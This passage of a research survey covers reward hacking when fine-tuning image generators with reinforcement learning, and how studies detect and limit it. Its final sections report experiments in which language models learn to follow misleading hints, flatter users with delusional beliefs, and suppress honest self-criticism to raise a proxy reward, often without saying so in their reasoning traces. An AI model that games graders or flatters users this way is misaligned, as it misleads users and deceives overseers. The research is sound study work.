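With PickScore as the judge, GRPO trains Stable Diffusion 3 as usual until its images score higher on average than the references. The researchers treat that as a sign of possible reward hacking. They then fine-tune the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to raise the scores of reference images and lower those of generated ones, using the loss

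$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\log R(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{gen}}\big[\log(1 - R(x))\big]$$

If the judge could fit this loss perfectly, its score for an image would be $p_{\mathrm{ref}}/(p_{\mathrm{ref}} + p_{\mathrm{gen}})$, where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{gen}}$ are the image's probabilities among the reference and generated images. Suppose 30% of the reference images are glossy, but the generator has drifted to 90%. Glossy images would then score 0.3/1.2, or 0.25, and the rest would score 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. Gloss, which used to raise the reward, would now lower it until the generator's share fell back to 30%. In practice the judge changes only a little at a time, so the correction is less complete.

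Adv-GRPO and ordinary Flow-GRPO reached almost the same proxy reward, with PickScores of 22.78 and 22.82. Twelve expert evaluators compared their images for 100 prompts and preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality 70.0% of the time. Retraining the judge therefore prevented some but not all of the damage that training on PickScore does to image quality.

A program that reads lettering has no weights to retrain, so the researchers supplemented its reward with the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference. Evaluators then preferred the look of the resulting images to that of Flow-GRPO's 85.3% of the time, and the lettering was equally accurate.

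The researchers also tried replacing the preference score with a small classifier trained to tell reference images from the generator's images. The classifier was built on DINO, a network that learned to represent images without human labels. Evaluators preferred the resulting generator to Stable Diffusion 3 without this training on aesthetics 72.4% of the time. GenEval rose from 0.61 to 0.69, although neither the classifier nor DINO receives the prompt. This improvement probably came from the references, which Qwen-Image had generated from the same prompts.

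The generator therefore learns partly to imitate Qwen-Image. Imitation alone does not explain the result, since evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO to a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning in over 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality. But the judge's standard of quality still comes from the reference images. When the researchers supplied anime pictures, Stable Diffusion 3 learned to draw anime. If malformed hands are as common in the references as in the generated images, nothing trains the judge to penalize them.

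### Larger judges

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance study, claims that a large enough reward model resists hacking. The researchers trained vision-language models with 1 to 26 billion parameters to answer whether one image is better than another, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. The comparison image was among the best of several that the generator had produced before reinforcement learning. They then used ReFL to train two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0.

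Human evaluators checked whether images for 240 prompts showed the elements the prompts described. The accuracy column shows how often the judge's choices matched human choices in datasets outside its training data.

| Judge's parameters | Accuracy | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
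| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger judges clearly helped Seedream, but on FLUX the two-billion-parameter judge had already delivered most of the gain. Fine-tuning the eight-billion-parameter judge on written reasoning also helped, raising Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6, nearly two thirds of the gain from moving to 26 billion parameters.

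These results show that larger judges can train better generators. Wu, Gao and colleagues base their separate claim that larger judges resist hacking on the variance of the reward late in training. This variance stayed high with the 26-billion-parameter judge and almost vanished with the smallest ones. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed onto uniform, high-scoring images.

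Variance can fall for other reasons. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a judge that is confident of "yes" for every image gives them all similar scores. Two images with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, although the odds of "yes" are about ten times higher for the second. High variance may also come from a noisy judge. Other researchers interpret the measure differently. Wang, Wei and colleagues present a gradual fall in the reward's standard deviation as a sign of healthy training, and Kao and colleagues describe HPSv3's wide spread as noise.

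A direct test would continue training the image generator with reward models of each size and have people rate the images at several stages for variety, appearance and content. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, larger reward models helped, but over-optimisation remained a problem at every size. The chef's hat example suggests that over-optimisation also persists with larger image reward models, since HPSv3 is far larger than the earlier CLIP-based scores.

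## Limiting the optimisation and checking the result

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and limit how far training goes by adding a KL penalty or stopping before the outputs deteriorate.

### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using rewards from GenEval's detector, from a program that reads text in images, and from PickScore. It ran each experiment with and without a KL penalty.

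The penalty is easy to compute for this kind of generator. At each denoising step, the trained and original generators each predict a slightly cleaner image, *m*, and add random noise with the same standard deviation *s*. The KL divergence for the step depends only on how far apart the two predictions are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\|m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2s^2}$$

If they predict 0.50 and 0.48 for one number in the image and *s* is 0.1, that number adds 0.02 to the divergence.

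The last four columns of the table rate images for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts that tests general quality.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
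| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

With GenEval as the reward, the runs with and without the penalty both reached 0.95, but technical quality, measured by DeQA, fell sharply without the penalty and barely changed with it. The text reward showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop in quality.

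With PickScore as the reward, the image scores are similar with and without the penalty, and the aesthetic score is higher without it. But the generator trained without the penalty had collapsed onto a single style, and it produced nearly identical pictures for the same prompt from different starting noise. None of the scores in the table measures this loss of variety.

Such a collapse can happen even with an accurate reward model. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it follows from maximising expected reward. Suppose a generator is equally likely to draw any of three pictures for a prompt, and a perfect judge scores them 1.00, 0.98 and 0.90. Always drawing the first gives the highest average reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy draws them 46%, 37% and 17% of the time. *TMPO* (2026) points out that the loss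 of variety matters for images because one prompt can have many good pictures, whereas a question put to a language model may have only one right answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because the penalised runs reached about the same reward with better images, although training took longer. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty worked much like early stopping for language models, but they compared gold rewards at equal KL divergence, whereas Liu and colleagues compared image quality at equal proxy reward. Both findings could hold, because an unpenalised run that stopped at the same divergence might have equally clean images but more wrong object counts.

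Early stopping also needs a signal other than the reward to show when to stop. DeQA would have worked for the GenEval run but not for the PickScore run, where it rose slightly while variety disappeared.

Liu and colleagues report very little reward hacking, though they acknowledge it still occurs on certain prompts. Other researchers found flat drawings and near-identical faces after training with Flow-GRPO, so the outcome probably depends on how strong the penalty is and how long the training runs.

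A penalty can raise the final score when a generator trains on several rewards. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that a penalty coefficient of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking on PickScore, HPSv2 and other secondary rewards. Compared with training without a penalty, the generator finished with a higher score on GenEval 2, a newer composition benchmark, and scored no lower on the other rewards. This is probably because easy gains on preference scores no longer dominated the early updates.

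### Smoothing the reward around each image

A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting model, useful or not. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* instead targets the tiny pixel changes that methods such as ReFL and DRaFT can exploit when they pass gradients through the judge. The method replaces an image's score with the lowest score among all images within a small distance ρ of it:

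$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \leq \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

The approximation takes one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. In an invented example, image A scores 0.30 with a gradient of length 5, and image B scores 0.29 with a gradient of length 1, so A's score is five times as sensitive to small changes. With ρ at 0.01, the smoothed scores are about 0.25 for A and 0.28 for B, so B now scores higher. The judge's weights don't change. The method also makes a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights before computing each update, so that a high score has to stay high under small changes to the generator too.

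The paper tested the idea by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measuring how sharply the score dropped nearby. During training, this sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. Many things changed together during the run, so the correlations don't prove that sharpness caused the other two scores to fall.

The next table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench. HPSv2 was the training reward, and the other two scores were outside it.

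| Training method | HPSv2.1 (× 100) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT-LV with smoothing | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp with smoothing | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL with smoothing | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |

Smoothing improved every score for every method, including the HPSv2.1 score, which makes the results harder to interpret. AlignProp with smoothing may have a higher PickScore because it exploits HPSv2 less, or because it learned more in the same number of steps. ReFL without smoothing beats AlignProp with smoothing on all three scores. A comparison at equal HPSv2.1 scores would separate the two explanations.

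The gains were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.45 to 22.38 and smoothing raised it to 22.51. Seventeen people also compared images, but the paper treats that study as supporting evidence because it was too small for firm conclusions.

### A separate target for each prompt

Training on several rewards can raise one at the expense of the others. Some prompts also leave less room for improvement than others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of attainable scores varied widely between prompts. It argues that using a single target for all prompts causes reward hacking, because training keeps pushing scores up on prompts whose images are already as good as they can get.

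The objective they criticise is a constant minus the weighted sum of the rewards. The constant itself is harmless, since it has no effect on the gradient. The problem is that the gradient never tells the generator to stop. Their method, PG-OT, gives each prompt its own stopping point:

1. Before training, the generator draws 50 images per prompt, and all the judges score them.
2. The program keeps the images on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other image equals or beats on every score while beating them on at least one.
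3. During training, optimal transport matches the scores of weaker new images to points on the frontier at the lowest total cost, where cost is squared distance. The update moves each image's scores towards its match.
4. At fixed intervals, GPT-4o looks for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds them, the program drops the judge responsible and returns to an earlier saved version.
5. With only reliable judges left, the best new images become the targets, so the frontier can advance.

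Suppose the frontier for a prompt has two images, with scores of (0.9, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.8) from two judges. Two new images score (0.5, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). Matching the first new image to (0.7, 0.8) and the second to (0.9, 0.6) gives a total squared distance of 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, while the opposite matching gives 0.32. The matching with the smaller total lets each new image improve towards the closest compromise between the judges.

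Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. They began with four scores, which were CLIP, a human preference score (HPS), and their own ICT and HP, both built in 2025. ICT measures whether the image contains what the text describes, and HP rates the image without the prompt. Only ICT and HP passed the checks. The table shows how often each trained generator beat the untrained one on several scores at once. The last column gives PG-OT's win rate against the generator in each row, from a study with ten annotators.

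| Training | Better on both ICT and HP | Better on all four scores | Worse on all four | People preferred PG-OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.3% |
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 61.3% |
| HPS alone | 20.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 74.2% |
| Weighted sum of all four | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 79.6% |
| Weighted sum with a target per prompt | 29.8% | 13.7% | 3.5% | 73.1% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% | – |

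The first column favours PG-OT, which trained on those two judges. The selection of judges may also be biased. Ba and colleagues classified ICT and HP as strong partly because they did well on Pick-High, but both models were trained on that dataset, and its labels rank detailed images first by design.

The human ratings are better evidence, but the "near 80%" win rate in the abstract is against a single weighted sum. People preferred PG-OT to the closest competitor, training on HP alone, 61.3% of the time. All seven win rates in the study are exact multiples of 1/93, which suggests that each is based on 93 decided comparisons, although the study used 300 prompts. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 61.3% result is about 51% to 71%. Much of PG-OT's advantage over the other methods may therefore come from using the HP judge.

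### Scoring a whole batch

To protect variety, some researchers reward whole sets of images. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) computed a reward for fairness and diversity on each small batch and shared it among the images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares generated images with real ones. A network turns every image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the two sets:

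$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have a standard deviation of 2 on that feature and a collapsed generator's images have 0.5, the FID is 2.25 even when the means match.

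Estimating FID reliably usually takes about 50,000 images, far too many for each training update. Li and colleagues therefore keep a smaller set of generated images, replace 1% of them with new ones from the same classes, and recompute the FID. Each new image gets the negative of this FID as its reward, so GRPO-style training favours replacements that bring the whole set closer to real photographs.

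They tested the method on SiT, which draws images from class labels instead of prompts. After 450 training steps, its FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. Training the same generator on ImageReward until the reward levelled off raised its FID to 34.26, and the images lost their variety and acquired strange rainbow patterns. For EDM2, which also draws from class labels, they used the reward only to choose how to blend saved versions of the model, and FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52.

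FID was both the reward and the test in these comparisons, which put ImageReward at a disadvantage. But for SiT, a related distance that uses features from a different network, DINOv2, also fell, from 230.39 to 164.88, so the gain doesn't come only from exploiting one network's features.

The approach is harder to apply when images are generated from prompts. Someone who asks for a watercolour doesn't want the generator to match a collection of photographs, and FID does not measure whether each image fits its prompt. A batch reward would probably have to supplement an alignment score.

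### GenEval as target and test

Liu and colleagues raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 by training on GenEval's own checks. They generated training prompts with the benchmark's scripts and removed any that matched test prompts, even if the objects were in a different order. They also gave partial credit, so an image with three giraffes instead of four earns 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Partial credit reduces the number of groups in which every image scores zero.

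Removing duplicate prompts prevents the generator from memorising the test, but the same detector still computes both the reward and the test score, so an exploit that raises the reward also raises the score. The runs with and without a KL penalty both scored 0.95 on GenEval, even though their DeQA scores were 4.01 and 2.77 respectively.

Tests less similar to the reward suggest that much of the gain in composition was real. Training another version on 60 kinds of object raised its score on 20 others from 0.64 to 0.90. Training on two to four objects raised accuracy at drawing five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations, the score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the numeracy score from 0.593 to 0.675, while the texture score fell slightly. These tests still rely on automatic judges, but together they are much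 stronger evidence than the score of 0.95.

GenEval's accuracy may also have changed since its developers compared it with human annotators in 2023. Its fixed detector can misjudge newer images, and training against it can favour images that it misjudges. "GenEval 2: Addressing benchmark drift in text-to-image evaluation" (Kamath et al., 2025), cited in *COMFYCLAW* (2026), a paper on image-generation workflows, proposes a replacement. The high scores after training on GenEval are consistent with drift, but measuring it would require comparing the detector's results with human grades on images from current generators.

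GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a vision-language model that answers separate questions about each image. Researchers can combine the answers with an arithmetic or a geometric mean. If four answers score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.52, so one missing detail lowers the geometric mean more. GenEval 2 can become a training target, just as GenEval did. *Flow-DPPO* already reports GenEval 2 scores after reinforcement learning, and anyone who uses the benchmark as a reward will need a different test.

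### Other judges and fresh prompts

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has a second vision-language model, InternVL3.5, answer the same GenEval 2 questions as the official judge. If only the official score rises, the generator has probably learned to exploit that judge. A rise in both scores is better evidence of real improvement, although neither judge will catch a fault that no question covers. The paper therefore adds four yes-or-no questions about visual styles that do not depend on the prompt. These could detect the drift towards anime that other rewards produced.

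A second judge helps less if it learned from similar data. Liu and colleagues suggest that image quality appeared to hold up when they trained on PickScore without a penalty because PickScore overlaps with the scores they used to measure quality. Judges can also share a weakness in the skill they are testing. When *UniGenBench++* (2025) examined 168 cases in which Gemini disagreed with people, 53% concerned composition or relations between objects.

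*DynT2I-Eval* (2026) keeps generating new test prompts, so a developer can't tune a model to a fixed list. Its results still depend on the automatic judge, and the paper recommends using human evaluation as well.

### Human ratings

Human ratings are most useful when raters don't know which model made which image. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed 37 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found that 17 had no human evaluation. Many of the others used fewer than 100 samples per model.

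Small samples can detect only large differences. With 100 independent comparisons, a model needs at least 61 wins for its lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. With 1,000 comparisons, 532 wins are enough. RePrompt's human study used only 30 examples.

The questions raters are asked matter as much as the sample size. For *Alchemist* (2025), three trained assessors compared each pair of images, and the majority decided. They judged relevance to the prompt, beauty, complexity and defects separately, so a gain in beauty could not hide a new defect. To study reward hacking, researchers should also ask raters about details that the prompt did not request. To detect a loss of variety, raters need to see several images for one prompt, or images for prompts that ask for different people and styles.

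### Exploits written out in plain language

These checks show that something has gone wrong, but not always what the model has learned. Biddulph and Carroll looked for a way to read the exploit directly. They optimised a language model's instructions with a method called GEPA:

1. One language model, the executor, attempts ten tasks with the current instructions.
2. A second, more capable model receives the tasks, answers and rewards, and rewrites the instructions.
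3. If the new instructions earn more on the same tasks, the program tests them on others and adds them to a pool.
4. The program picks instructions from the pool to improve next, and finally returns the set with the highest average reward.

They tested three environments, each with a proxy reward that pays for bad behaviour:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the proxy pays for following it.
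- In Targeted Sycophancy, users ask about delusional ideas. The proxy pays for agreement if the user's history shows uncritical trust in AI, and for a sensible reply otherwise.
- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases and then has to criticise its own links. The grader reads the criticism, so honest doubts can lower the reward.

The table describes the instructions with the highest proxy reward in each environment. For Hinted MMLU, it covers the version that hides the hint in a question's metadata. The last column counts only cases where the exploit was possible.

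| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Rate of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The Word Chain instructions told the model to call every link valid and never express doubt. The Targeted Sycophancy instructions divided users into believers and sceptics and gave a separate strategy for each.

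Biddulph and Carroll compared these instructions with the reasoning traces of models that had learned the same tasks through reinforcement learning. They used GPT-5 to check whether each text stated the exploit. Among models that hacked often, the instructions stated it more consistently than the reasoning traces did in all three environments. The gap was widest in Word Chain, where the reasoning traces of these models mentioned the exploit in about 1% of cases.

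The conditions favoured the instructions in two ways. The researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, so its trace could omit them. In most runs they also asked the second model to look for exploits. Without that request, GEPA found the exploit much less often in Word Chain and Targeted Sycophancy. Only one Word Chain run found it without the request, and the resulting instructions stated the exploit 32% of the time, compared with 93% with the request.

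The researchers then had a language model delete the passages that described the exploit. On average, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and hacking became less common. In Word Chain, the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49 and the rate of hacking fell from 47% to 25%.

Those results came from telling the editing model which exploit to remove. With only a general definition of reward hacking, it did about as well in the other two environments but barely helped in Word Chain, where hacking fell only to 43%. It did not recognise "Do NOT include critique" as an exploit, because it had not seen that users were asking for criticism. Deletion can also be incomplete. One set of instructions still included a direction to use words such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

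### What carries over to a trained prompt writer

When a prompt-writing model is trained by updating its weights, developers have no single set of instructions to edit, and they can't read the general rule it learned from one finished prompt, such as a prompt for a magical yacht. RePrompt's reasoning traces may not reveal the rule either, since the traces in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments often left out the exploit. Even if a developer filters out an artist's name that the model often uses, its prompts can still describe the same style in other words.

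GEPA could help recover the rule. In some runs, Biddulph and Carroll gave the second model some answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and asked it for instructions that would reproduce the trained model's behaviour. This raised the final proxy reward in Word Chain by 0.18. A developer could do the same with a trained prompt writer, and look for instructions that make the language model from before that training write similar prompts. One instruction might be "add people to empty scenes".

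Another option is to optimise the prompt writer's instructions from the start, instead of its weights. Each GEPA run used about 1,000 scored outputs, while RePrompt's reinforcement learning generated 12,000 images. The results would probably be somewhat worse, because in two of the three environments no instructions fully matched reinforcement learning. A single set of instructions can also hold less detail than a model's weights.

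Biddulph and Carroll worked only with text tasks, and exploits can be harder to recognise when the score is for images. The instruction "Never express doubt" is easy to recognise as an exploit when the user has asked for criticism. "Describe warm evening light" is harder to judge, because it might exploit a preference score that favours glossy images or be good advice for many prompts. A developer could generate images with and without the instruction and ask people who don't know which is which to compare them.
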